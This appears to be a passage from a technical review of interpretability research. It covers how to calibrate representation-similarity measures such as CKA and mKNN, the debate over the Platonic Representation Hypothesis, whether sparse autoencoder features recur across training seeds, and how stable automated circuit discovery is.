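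Another approach compares how two networks arrange the same $n$ inputs, for example which inputs each network places close together. This doesn't require matching units, because reordering a network's units or rotating its activations doesn't change these relations between inputs.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the arrangement as a whole. Let $X$ and $Y$ be tables of the two networks' activations, with one row per input and the average of each column subtracted. Linear CKA is

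$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\|X^\top Y\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of a matrix. It ranges from 0 to 1, and is high when pairs of inputs that are similar in one network are also similar in the other.

Mutual nearest neighbours, or mKNN, compares only the surroundings of each input. If $N_X(i)$ and $N_Y(i)$ are the $k$ inputs closest to input $i$ in each network, then

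$$\mathrm{mKNN}(X,Y) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_X(i)\cap N_Y(i)|}{k}.$$

It depends on which inputs are neighbours and not on how far apart they are.

To find a null baseline for either measure, researchers can shuffle the inputs of one network, so that its activations for a picture of a dog are compared with the other network's activations for, say, a bridge. Under shuffling, the average mKNN is $k/(n-1)$, whatever the networks. The average CKA depends on the networks. As Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, show, it is exactly

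$$\frac{\sqrt{r_X r_Y}}{n-1},$$

where $r_X$ and $r_Y$ are the effective dimensions of the activations. A network's effective dimension is 1 if its activations vary along a single direction, and rises to $r$ if they vary equally along $r$ directions.

| Measure | What it compares | Null baseline | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean maximum cosine | Directions of $m$ features in $d$ dimensions | At most about $\sqrt{2\ln m/d}$ | 0.16 for 16,384 features in 768 dimensions |
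| Jaccard overlap | Circuits of $k$ edges out of $E$ | About $k/(2E-k)$ | 0.003 for 200 edges out of 32,491 |
| CKA | Arrangement of all $n$ inputs | $\sqrt{r_X r_Y}/(n-1)$ | 0.10 for effective dimensions of 100 and 1,024 inputs |
| mKNN | The $k$ nearest neighbours of each input | $k/(n-1)$ | 0.01 for 10 neighbours and 1,024 inputs |

The CKA baseline in the table would be 0.49 if the effective dimension were 500 instead of 100. So a CKA of 0.5 could mean substantial agreement between one pair of networks and almost none beyond chance between another.

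### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

These baselines matter most for claims about AI models in general. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks trained on different data, with different objectives, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. Images and text are like different shadows of the same world, so models that learn enough from either should end up representing the world in similar ways. One proposed reason is that few representations suit many tasks at once, so models have fewer options as they become more general.

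Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on more tasks resembled each other more. They also gave 1,024 images from Wikipedia to vision models and the images' captions to language models, then measured mKNN with ten neighbours. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbourhoods matched those of the vision models.

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) argued that there are two reasons larger models can score higher on measures of agreement than smaller models, even if they have no more in common.

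One is width, the number of dimensions in a model's activations. Suppose two networks' activations are unrelated, with a variance of 1 in every dimension. The numerator of CKA adds up the squared covariances between every dimension of one network and every dimension of the other. Each covariance is 0 on average, but in a sample of $n$ inputs its square averages $1/(n-1)$. With widths $d_X$ and $d_Y$ there are $d_X d_Y$ of these squares, so their expected sum is

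$$\frac{d_X d_Y}{n-1}.$$

After CKA's normalisation, this leaves a baseline that grows roughly in proportion to width divided by the number of inputs. Gröger and colleagues prove for a simple model that when two networks do share a signal, however weak, CKA still approaches 1 as the networks get wider with the number of inputs fixed. mKNN's baseline doesn't depend on width.

The other cause is depth. Nobody knows in advance which layers of two models should correspond, so researchers often compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the highest score. For models with 12 and 24 layers, that is the best of 288 comparisons. Deeper models require more comparisons, which makes a high score by chance more likely. The expected maximum of $M$ chance scores exceeds their average by up to an amount proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$. In a simulation with random numbers in place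 of activations, the highest CKA rose as the number of layers increased from 2 to 128.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both problems by putting shuffled data through the whole analysis:

1. Compute the similarity of every pair of layers and take the maximum, $T_{\text{obs}}$.
2. Shuffle the inputs of one model, using the same order in all its layers, and compute the maximum again. Repeat this $K$ times, typically between 200 and 500.
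3. Sort the $K$ shuffled scores together with $T_{\text{obs}}$ and find the threshold $\tau$ below which about 95% of them lie.
4. Rescale the original score so that the threshold becomes 0 and perfect similarity stays at 1:

$$T_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{T_{\text{obs}}-\tau}{1-\tau},\, 0\right).$$

A raw score of 0.5 becomes 0.44 if the threshold is 0.1, but only 0.17 if it is 0.4. The share of scores at least as high as $T_{\text{obs}}$ also gives a p-value. Taking the maximum before calibrating is essential, because when Gröger and colleagues calibrated each pair of layers separately and then took the maximum, unrelated models still appeared more similar the more layers they had.

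Gröger and colleagues then repeated the comparison of language and vision models on 204 pairs. Calibration reduced the correlation between a language model's capability and its CKA with vision models from 0.86 to 0.45. For a version of CKA that already corrects for the number of inputs, the correlation fell from 0.65 to −0.01. For mKNN it barely changed, from 0.85 to 0.84. They concluded that apparent global convergence largely disappears after calibration, while models do increasingly agree about which inputs are neighbours. They found no such agreement about the exact distances between neighbours. They named their narrower claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

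Convergence here means that similarity increases with capability. All 204 pairs were still more similar than chance on both kinds of measure, so the result doesn't rule out some global structure shared by vision and language models.

### How local is the agreement?

Later studies dispute both halves of this conclusion. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) argues that 1,024 images are too few to test fine detail. In such a small collection, the closest match to a photo of a car may be any other vehicle, and both models will select it because nothing closer is available. With millions of images, the vision model's closest match might be a car in the same pose, and the language model's might be a caption about the same make. When Koepke and colleagues increased the collection to 15 million, mKNN with ten neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. This is still far above the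 baseline of less than one in a million, but it means that the models share less than 1% of their neighbours. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections. When the number of neighbours was set to 1% of the collection, agreement between vision and language models stayed stable as the collection grew. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of model share broad categories but organise the details differently.

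Shi and colleagues found a similar contrast when they increased a collection from 256 to 16,384 images. The typical overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085, while the overlap between copies of a Pythia model trained from different seeds hardly changed. Retrained copies of one model therefore seem to agree at a finer level of detail than vision and language models do.

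You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, object to the contrast between local and global because CKA and mKNN differ in more than scale. CKA depends on numerical similarities, while mKNN depends only on which inputs are related. To separate the two differences, they used a global measure that depends only on which inputs are linked. They built each model's minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs, and counted the links that two models' trees share. After calibration, this overlap generally increased with model size, as mKNN did.

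They then required the lengths of the shared links to match as well. Each shared link between inputs $i$ and $j$ counted for

$$w_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{|\log \tilde D_X(i,j) - \log \tilde D_Y(i,j)|}{\tau}\right),$$

where $\tilde D_X$ and $\tilde D_Y$ are distances in the two models on a common scale, and $\tau$ now sets how much mismatch to tolerate. At $\tau = 0.1$, a link whose lengths differ by about 10% counts for a little over a third. At this setting, the average score was 39% of its original value for neighbours and 35% for trees. At $\tau = 0.01$ both were below 6%, and the increase with model size had also weakened. You and colleagues conclude that models converge on which inputs are related, at both scales, and much less on distances.

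Shi and colleagues doubt that the tree measure is global. A minimum spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour, and about 88% of the links shared between vision and language models were of this kind. Tree overlap therefore mostly measures nearest-neighbour overlap.

They also question the evidence against global convergence. The layers with the highest effective dimension determine the threshold for the best pair of layers, and these may not be the layers where the models agree most. Among the LLaMA language models, calibrating the maximum changed the correlation between model size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85. When Shi and colleagues instead calibrated CKA at fixed layers, halfway through the models or at the end, the trend kept its original direction in all four families they tested. But in one family, preparing the activations differently reversed the trends in both CKA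 and mKNN. Two of the families also had only three model sizes, so these results leave open whether models converge globally. The evidence that models agree about neighbours is stronger, provided that the neighbourhoods are broad.

### Three standards of sameness

None of these scores shows whether two networks work in the same way, which can mean at least three things. Networks have the *same parts* if their features or components correspond. They show the *same effect under intervention* if changing something in one network has the same consequences as making the corresponding change in the other. They use the *same algorithm* if they go through the same steps, whichever parts carry them out.

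Cosine matching and Jaccard overlap test whether networks have the same parts. CKA and mKNN are more loosely related measures, since they compare how networks arrange inputs without identifying any parts. These arrangements can match even if the networks don't use them.

One test of effects is model stitching, which Huh and colleagues describe as earlier evidence for convergence. Researchers run an input through the first layers of one model, apply a simple learned conversion to the activations, and pass the result through the later layers of another model. If the combined model performs well, the second model can use what the first one computed. Another test uses steering vectors, which are directions that change a model's behaviour when added to its activations. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* reports that these carry over between retrained models to varying degrees, depending on how much the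 rotation between the models affects them. Networks can pass such tests without having the same parts. Koepke and colleagues cite studies in which models remained functionally compatible although their internal representations didn't align.

The same algorithm is the hardest standard to test, because researchers usually don't know what algorithm either network uses. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a way to compare algorithms without identifying them. They call two interpretations equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Their procedure, Congruity, approximates this as follows. It creates variants of each model by altering components outside the circuit for the task, which should leave the algorithm intact. It then checks whether two variants of model A are closer to each other than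 to a variant of model B, where distance depends on how well a linear map can turn one set of activations into the other. It does the same from B's side and repeats the process many times. If $p$ is the proportion of checks in which variants of the same model are closer, the score is

$$1 - |2p - 1|.$$

The score is 0 if variants of the same model are always closer together than variants of different models, and 1 if this is true only half the time, in which case distance doesn't help identify which model a variant came from.

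Sun and Toneva first tried this on a task where they knew the answer. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms for it, four based on sorting the list and two on counting, and made 100 transformers for each. All 600 were at least 96% accurate, so their outputs alone would hardly distinguish them. Pairs of transformers with the same algorithm scored high. Pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, and pairs with one sorting and one counting algorithm averaged 0.01.

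Sun and Toneva then turned to the Mary and John task. Earlier studies had found that GPT-2 small and medium use one circuit for it and that Pythia models of all sizes use another. The circuit has more components in larger Pythia models but the same interpretation, so comparing components would exaggerate the differences between those models. Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. This fits the earlier findings, but the families also differ in architecture and training data, and any measure sensitive to those differences would have grouped the models the same way. Two pairs of models from different families scored higher than expected, and Sun and Toneva couldn't fully explain why.

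They also prove a limit on how far two interpretations $A_1$ and $A_2$ can differ:

$$d_{\text{interp}}(A_1, A_2) \le \kappa_1 + \kappa_2 + d_{\text{repr}} + \text{error terms}.$$

Here $d_{\text{repr}}$ is the distance between the models' representations, and $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_2$ measure how much the implementations of each interpretation can vary. A vague interpretation, such as "the model outputs the name that occurs once", fits very different networks, so its $\kappa$ is large and similar representations guarantee little.

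Unrelated networks get low scores on the other measures, but on Congruity a distance that picked up only noise would give a score near 1, the same as for identical algorithms. A high score is therefore convincing only if the same distance, on the same task, gives low scores to models known to use different algorithms.

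## Do sparse autoencoders find the same features from different seeds?

When researchers train two SAEs on the same activations from different seeds, any disagreement comes from the method, because the model is the same. If an SAE's latents are the model's features, the second SAE should contain the same latents in a different order. Disagreement matters most to researchers who hope to list all of a model's features, for example to check that it never lies, because two lists that differ can't both be complete.

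### Shared and unshared latents

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on the output of the sixth MLP in Pythia 160M. Both SAEs received the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, and only their random starting weights differed. Each latent has an encoder direction, which determines how strongly an activation switches it on, and a decoder direction, which it adds to the reconstructed activation. Paulo and Belrose matched the latents of the two SAEs one to one, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both matchings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

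Only 42% of the latents were shared between seeds. In Llama 3 8B, a larger model, the figure was 30% with about 131,000 latents. The cosine similarities between matched latents formed two groups, one high and one low, so the result doesn't depend much on the exact threshold. It also hardly changed when several latents could have the same partner.

Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia. About 35% of the latents in a typical SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every latent had the same independent 42% chance of recurring, only $0.58^8$, or about 1%, would be missing from all eight. Some latents must therefore recur often and others hardly ever. The proportion unique to one SAE fell slowly as the number of seeds grew, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero. This suggests some latents would stay unique however many SAEs one trained, though nine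 seeds are few for such an extrapolation.

Many of the unshared latents looked meaningful. Paulo and Belrose had a language model describe what activates each latent, then scored how well the description predicted the latent's activity on other text. Latents that recurred in more SAEs had higher scores on average, but many that appeared in only one also scored well. One latent responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87. Its partner in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of 0.10 with it and responded to characters inside longer words. Someone who had trained only that other SAE might never have found the latent for country names.

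Paulo and Belrose concluded that SAE features are a "pragmatically useful decomposition of activation space" and not a complete, universal list. They attributed the differences between seeds to the training objective, which has many local optima (solutions that no small adjustment improves), but they had expected these solutions to overlap more.

### How often each latent returns

Comparing two SAEs can show only whether a latent recurs, not how often. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2, which let them estimate how often each latent recurs. The SAEs again differed only in their starting weights. Each was a TopK SAE with 16,384 latents and $k = 64$, meaning that only the 64 most active latents could contribute to rebuilding the activation at a given token.

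Gerasimov and colleagues took one SAE as an anchor and looked for each of its latents in the other $N = 95$. If $a_i$ is the decoder direction of latent $i$ and $b_j^{(s)}$ is that of latent $j$ in SAE $s$, the estimated reappearance probability is

$$\hat p_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{s=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\Big[\max_j \cos\big(a_i, b_j^{(s)}\big) \ge 0.7\Big],$$

where the bracket counts as 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A latent with a counterpart in 76 of the 95 SAEs has an estimate of 0.8, with a standard error of about 0.04.

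The average was about 0.75. This is much higher than Paulo and Belrose's 42%, but the measure is more lenient because it ignores encoder directions. The model, the location within it and the number of latents also differ. About 52% of latents were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%.

Unstable latents were active on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, so removing one would do less damage even if it were equally important when active. To compensate, Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable latents for every stable one, which roughly equalised the total activity removed, and repeated each random selection ten times. Removing the stable latents still made the rebuilt activations much less accurate. It also made GPT-2 considerably worse at predicting the next token when they put those activations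 back into the model. Most of what an SAE captures about GPT-2's predictions therefore seems to be in the latents that recur.

Stable and unstable latents also responded to different kinds of text. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of the descriptions of unstable latents and 11.3% of those of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4.1% of the unstable descriptions and 32.0% of the stable ones. A typical unstable latent responded to words containing "cran", and a typical stable one responded to the phrase "no longer".

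As Gerasimov and colleagues increased training from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the proportion of unstable latents fell and then levelled off at about 8%. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, found that features take more data to stabilise than reconstruction does. They compared Gemma 2 SAEs trained on less data with one trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, the reconstructed activations preserved the model's predictions nearly as well, but only 2% of the latents met a strict matching criterion. With 50 million, 29% did. Good reconstruction therefore doesn't show that another run would produce the same features.

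### Two sets of axes for one plane

A latent can fail to recur even though both SAEs have captured the same information. Suppose that some of a model's activations lie evenly around a circle in a plane, as they might for the hours on a clock. A latent's activity can't be negative, so an SAE needs at least three directions to reach every point. One seed might lead to directions at 0°, 120° and 240°:

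$$a_1 = (1,\,0), \quad a_2 = (-0.5,\,0.87), \quad a_3 = (-0.5,\,-0.87).$$

Another might lead to directions at 60°, 180° and 300°:

$$b_1 = (0.5,\,0.87), \quad b_2 = (-1,\,0), \quad b_3 = (0.5,\,-0.87).$$

Both sets can rebuild any point on the circle. For the point at 30°, for example,

$$(0.87,\,0.5) = 1.15\,a_1 + 0.58\,a_2 = 1.15\,b_1 + 0.58\,b_3,$$

apart from rounding. The number of active latents and their total activity are the same in both cases. Across the whole circle neither set has an advantage, so the random start decides between them. Each direction is 60° from its nearest counterpart, which gives a cosine of 0.5. At a threshold of 0.7 the SAEs share no features, although their latents span exactly the same plane.

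Now suppose that the activations occur only at 0°, 120° and 240°, perhaps because the model distinguishes only morning, afternoon and night. The first set can represent each of these with one latent of activity 1. The second set needs two latents with a total activity of 2, since $(1, 0) = b_1 + b_3$. A penalty on activity would now favour the first set, and every successful run should find it. A TopK SAE that allows two active latents would not favour either set, because both rebuild the points perfectly within the limit. This may be one reason why raising $k$ made latents less stable in the experiments of Paulo and Belrose and in those of Gerasimov and colleagues.

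The example is a case of non-identifiability, meaning that the data and training criteria allow more than one answer. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) makes the general point that accurate reconstruction alone cannot determine the feature directions.

Gerasimov and colleagues argue that something similar often happens in real SAEs. They took the main directions along which one SAE's unstable latents varied and found that these accounted for the unstable latents of other SAEs almost as well. They also built artificial data in 32 dimensions from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs trained on these data recovered the other 80 almost every time, but latents for the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

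In GPT-2, however, the shared region is much larger than a plane. The unstable latents had an effective dimension of 59% to 65% of the available 768, compared with about 80% for the stable ones. A random subspace with 59% of the dimensions would contain, on average, 59% of the squared length of any direction, so two subspaces of this size would overlap considerably by chance. But a classifier trained to recognise one SAE's unstable latents from their directions worked about as well on another SAE, so these latents do occupy a recognisable region. It is unclear whether that region consists of many small planes like the one in the example, and Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge they haven't shown that every unstable feature arises in this way.

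Separate work also gives reason to expect some latents to behave like this. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues argue in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) that many concepts lie on continuous low-dimensional shapes, such as a circle, rather than along single directions. An SAE can capture such a shape with a small group of latents that together span it, or with many latents that each cover a small part. Looking at the latents one at a time would rarely reveal the shape.

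### Does a match mean the same feature?

If SAEs share regions of activation space, a latent might pass the 0.7 threshold by matching a latent for a different, nearby feature. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026) checked whether matched latents were active on the same tokens. In SAEs for Pythia 70M with $k = 64$, the activities of matched latents had a median correlation of 0.90, compared with a median of at most 0.03 for each latent's second-best match. Most matched latents therefore seem to represent the same feature.

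Lim and colleagues also found that latents with many close neighbours were more stable. They had expected these latents to be less stable, since a crowded region should leave more freedom to choose different directions. The result shows that crowding by itself doesn't make latents unstable, but it doesn't refute the explanation based on shared subspaces.

Latents that are active in the same places can still have different effects when an experimenter removes them. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this in two vision models. For each latent, Li measured the change $\delta$ in the model's output after removing the latent, and the change $\delta'$ after removing its match in the other SAE instead. A pair passed if

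$$\frac{\sum \|\delta' - \delta\|^2}{\sum \|\delta\|^2} \le 0.25,$$

with the sums taken over a set of images. A match that changed the output in the same direction but by half as much would just pass.

Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the model, the layer and the number of latents. None passed when Li shuffled the matches, or when the second SAE had random decoder directions that stayed fixed during training. In a separate setting, Li had found that the cosines that best predicted whether a pair would pass were 0.71 for the encoder directions and 0.96 for the decoder directions. A cosine of 0.7 may therefore be enough to identify corresponding latents, but not to assume that they are interchangeable in an experiment.

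### Stability by dictionary size

Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries (an SAE's dictionary is its set of latents) overlapped less, and concluded that SAEs seem to diverge with scale. Gerasimov and colleagues found a less regular pattern across three language models. For five of the nine layers they compared, the table shows the percentage and approximate number of latents that recurred in at least 95% of the other SAEs, at the smallest and largest dictionary sizes.

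| Model | Number of latents | Percentage recurring | Approximate number recurring |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 4 | 16,384 → 65,536 | 33.9% → 38.7% | 5,600 → 25,400 |
| GPT-2, layer 7 | 16,384 → 65,536 | 44.7% → 43.2% | 7,300 → 28,300 |
| GPT-2, layer 10 | 16,384 → 65,536 | 48.4% → 43.3% | 7,900 → 28,400 |
| Pythia 160M, layer 7 | 16,384 → 65,536 | 51.3% → 31.6% | 8,400 → 20,700 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 7 | 16,384 → 65,536 | 65.3% → 58.8% | 10,700 → 38,500 |

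Small differences in these percentages may mean little. In another comparison, Gerasimov and colleagues found 52% stable latents, rather than 44.7%, for SAEs with the same settings as the smaller GPT-2 layer 7 SAEs. But the number of recurring latents increased in every row, even where the percentage fell sharply. A larger dictionary can therefore contain more reproducible features and also a larger proportion of irreproducible ones.

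Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, propose a theory that would explain this. They assume that every representation is a sum of a few "atomic" features from a very large fixed set. They then prove that, under certain conditions, an SAE with too few latents recovers the most common atomic features, and a larger one recovers more of them. Rarer features are less certain to be recovered. The theory predicts that features found by a small SAE will persist in larger ones. In a test on a Gemini embedding model, which turns a text into a single vector, 72.6% of the latents in a 4,096-latent SAE had a counterpart in every larger SAE they trained, up to 131,072 latents. Their experiments covered only embedding models, so they don't show whether the same holds inside language models that generate text.

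### The case for making consistency a priority

In *Position*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should treat agreement between seeds as an essential test of an SAE. Without that agreement, researchers must interpret a new set of features after every training run, and any circuit they describe in terms of those features is hard to replicate. Song and colleagues think Paulo and Belrose were too pessimistic about how much agreement is possible.

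Their argument begins with a theorem about ideal conditions. It assumes that every activation is a sum of at most $k$ features, and that no two different combinations of $k$ features produce the same activation. If two SAEs with this property reconstruct sufficiently varied data perfectly, using at most $k$ latents at a time, they must have the same directions apart from order and scale. Real SAEs only approximate these conditions. For example, Gerasimov and colleagues' SAEs with $k = 64$ left about 11% of the variance in GPT-2's activations unexplained.

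Song and colleagues measure consistency by matching two SAEs one to one and averaging the absolute cosines of their decoder directions. TopK SAEs for Pythia 160M scored 0.80, far above what random directions would produce. This does not necessarily contradict Paulo and Belrose's 42%, because an average of 0.80 can include many latents below the 0.7 threshold. For example, 60% of pairs could have a cosine of 0.95 and the other 40% a cosine of 0.575. Song and colleagues also used half as many latents, studied a different part of the model, and selected the training settings that gave the highest consistency. The score varied with how often latents were active, from an average of 0.51 for the rarest to 0.96 for the most common.

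Song and colleagues claim that consistency indicates whether an SAE has found the true features. They tested this on artificial data, where they could measure recovery by matching the SAE's latents to known features. With 16 features in 8 dimensions, TopK SAEs scored 0.97 for recovery and standard SAEs scored 0.63, and consistency followed recovery closely during training. Random directions would have scored roughly 0.6 in such a small space, so the standard SAEs had recovered almost nothing. When an SAE had 160 latents for 80 true features, it scored 0.95 for recovery but only 0.77 for consistency, because the spare latents differed between runs. On this evidence, low consistency doesn't imply that an SAE has missed the true features, and Song and colleagues describe consistency as a practical lower bound on recovery.

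*Beyond SAEs* (2026) shows that consistency between seeds can exceed recovery of the true features, so it isn't always a lower bound. On artificial data with about 9,000 equally common features, standard SAEs scored 0.94 for consistency but only 0.78 for recovery. The five kinds of SAE compared still ranked in the same order on both measures. TopK SAEs scored 0.53 for consistency and 0.61 for recovery, while another method scored 0.98 on both. Consistency may therefore be more useful for ranking methods by accuracy than for estimating how accurate each one is.

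The studies also disagree about which kind of SAE is more consistent. Song and colleagues favour TopK SAEs, whereas Paulo and Belrose found more agreement with standard SAEs, which penalise activity instead of limiting the number of active latents. Brzozowski and Chung (2026) discuss this conflict in *Ablating Archetypes* but don't resolve it. The results may differ because the studies had different numbers of dead latents, which are never active and lower the average if researchers include them. Gerasimov and colleagues' results support Paulo and Belrose. At a similar level of sparsity, 81% of latents in standard SAEs were stable, compared with 52% in TopK SAEs. But the standard SAEs were less accurate, explaining 83% of the variance in GPT-2's activations, compared with 89% for the TopK SAEs.

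### Training for stability

Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, tried to raise consistency by penalising large weights in the SAE. In TopK SAEs for Pythia 70M, this increased the proportion of live latents that met Paulo and Belrose's criterion from under 2% to about 35%. It also killed about 90% of the latents, leaving only 1,699 of 16,384 alive with $k = 40$. The number of shared latents therefore rose much less than the proportion did, from at most about 330 to about 600.

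When Jedryszek and Crook steered with the surviving latents, the text changed in the expected way 13.0% of the time, up from 6.3%, counting only latents for which they had a valid description. They suspect that the penalty works largely by finding a suitable dictionary size, but they didn't train an SAE with about 1,700 latents and no penalty to test this.

Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from several SAEs, removed near-duplicates and built a new SAE from the 16,384 latents that recurred most often. After brief training, this stable SAE explained about as much variance as an ordinary SAE and had far fewer unstable latents. It did slightly better on two standard tests of SAE quality and slightly worse on two others. An SAE built from the least recurrent latents was much less accurate. During that training, though, some latents in the stable SAE shifted towards directions that recur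 less often, which suggests that these directions help with reconstruction.

Neither method shows that the stable latents are the model's true features. Pooling selects latents because they recur, so their recurrence isn't independent evidence for them.

### What would decide between the accounts?

If SAEs provide one useful decomposition among many, as Paulo and Belrose argue, different runs will continue to disagree even as training improves. Song and colleagues expect runs to converge, though not on every feature, as the dictionary size, sparsity and amount of data approach suitable values. In Gerasimov and colleagues' main setting, 8% of latents were still unstable after a thousandfold increase in training, which favours Paulo and Belrose's view. But those SAEs all had the same $k$ and the same number of latents. A stronger test would vary both, train for long enough at each setting,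 and check whether any combination eliminates the unstable latents without reducing accuracy.

On the subspace view, researchers should compare the subspaces spanned by groups of latents rather than individual latents. They could test this view by removing a group of unstable latents from one SAE and the corresponding group from another. If it is correct, the two removals should change the model's output in nearly the same way, even where removing individual latents doesn't. Because the shared region in GPT-2 is so large, the test should also include removing random subspaces of the same size, and the effects of removing the two groups should match more closely than the effects of those random removals.

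A reproducible subspace could still contain individual features that current SAEs fail to separate, as in Gerasimov and colleagues' artificial data, where the 20 features in the plane were real. They partly recovered these features by subtracting the ones the SAE had already identified and looking for clusters in what was left. However, they had to know how many features to look for, which nobody knows for a real language model. In the clock example, the equivalent test is whether activations gather at three points or spread around the circle. Clusters would support Song and colleagues' hope that better methods will find the same features every time. If the activations were spread evenly, no method could do this, because any choice of axes would be arbitrary.

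## Does circuit discovery give the same circuit when repeated?

Unlike SAE training, circuit discovery involves little randomness, so researchers who repeat a circuit analysis on the same model mostly have to change the prompts or the settings. There are many options for both.

### How an algorithm picks a circuit

Wang and colleagues found the Mary and John circuit largely by hand. Later methods automate the search. Like patching by hand, they compare an original prompt $x$ with a corrupted version $x'$. Each edge $e$ carries a signal $M_e$ from one component to another, and its effect is

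$$S(e) = Y(x, M_e(x')) - Y(x, M_e(x)),$$

where $Y$ is a score for the output, such as how much higher the model rates "Mary" than "John". Measuring this directly takes a separate run for every edge and prompt. For all the edges of GPT-2 small, 100 prompts would require over three million runs.

Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all the effects at once:

1. Run the model on $x$ and $x'$, and record the signal on every edge.
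2. Compute the gradient of $Y$ on the original prompt, which is how fast the score changes as each signal changes.
3. Estimate each edge's effect as $(M_e(x') - M_e(x)) \cdot \partial Y / \partial M_e$.
4. Average the estimates over all prompts.
5. Keep the edges with the largest averages, up to a chosen number or cutoff.

A variant called EAP-IG replaces the single gradient with an average over several points between the original and the corrupted prompt.

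ACDC (automatic circuit discovery) works by elimination. It starts with the whole model as the circuit $C$ and tests the edges one after another, replacing each edge's signal with the corrupted one. It removes the edge permanently if

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{full}} \,\|\, p_{C \setminus e}) - \mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{full}} \,\|\, p_{C}) < \tau,$$

where KL measures how far the circuit's predictions are from the full model's. A higher threshold $\tau$ gives a smaller circuit.

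A made-up case shows how these methods can disagree. Suppose two edges carry signals $a$ and $b$, and the output score is $\min(a+b, 1)$. Both signals are 1 on the original prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, so either alone is enough to produce the full score. EAP drops both edges, because the score is already at its maximum and the gradient is zero. EAP-IG lowers both signals together. The gradient is 1 for half of the way, so each edge gets an effect of −0.5 and EAP-IG may keep both. ACDC removes whichever edge it tests first, because the other still produces the full score, and then has to keep the second, so the circuit depends on the order of testing.

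Real models contain similar redundancy, such as the backup heads that Wang and colleagues found. Analysts must also choose how to corrupt the prompts, whether to replace signals with values from the corrupted prompts, averages or zeros, which output score to use, and where to set the cutoff.

### Changing the prompts and settings

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a circuit as an estimate from a sample of prompts, so it should come with a measure of uncertainty. They first computed exact effects for the edges of GPT-2 small. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was about half the mean effect. When the effects were estimated with EAP, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

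Averaging over many prompts reduces this noise. If the standard deviation equals the mean, the average over 100 prompts has a standard error of 10% of the mean. That is precise enough to identify the strongest edges, but edges near the cutoff can easily fall on either side of it in a new sample.

Méloux and colleagues then varied the prompts in three ways. They drew 100 bootstrap samples, which are random samples of the original prompts with repeats allowed. They also generated new datasets and paraphrased the prompts. The table gives averages over GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B, on up to three tasks. Circuit error is the proportion of prompts on which the circuit's answer differs from the full model's.

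| Change to the prompts | Jaccard overlap between circuits | Circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap samples | 0.561 | 0.440 |
| New datasets | 0.790 | 0.300 |
| Paraphrases | 0.799 | 0.150 |

Two circuits of equal size with an overlap of 0.561 share about 72% of their edges. Oddly, resampling the original prompts changed the circuits more than writing new ones did, possibly because a bootstrap sample leaves out about 37% of the original prompts and so contains less information than a new dataset of the same size. The paraphrasing average also omits one of the tasks. The ranking is therefore weak evidence about which kind of change affects the circuits most.

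Changing the settings could alter the circuit even more. One task was to complete a sentence with a later year than the one it mentions. On this task, two versions of EAP-IG found circuits of 10 and 28 edges in the instruction-tuned Llama model. The circuits shared three edges, an overlap of 0.086. Each disagreed with the full model on about 20% of prompts, so neither was clearly better. Overlaps were sometimes just as low on the Mary and John task, but those circuits had only 3 to 12 edges and disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts. Because they didn't work, their differences are weak evidence about whether working circuits would agree.

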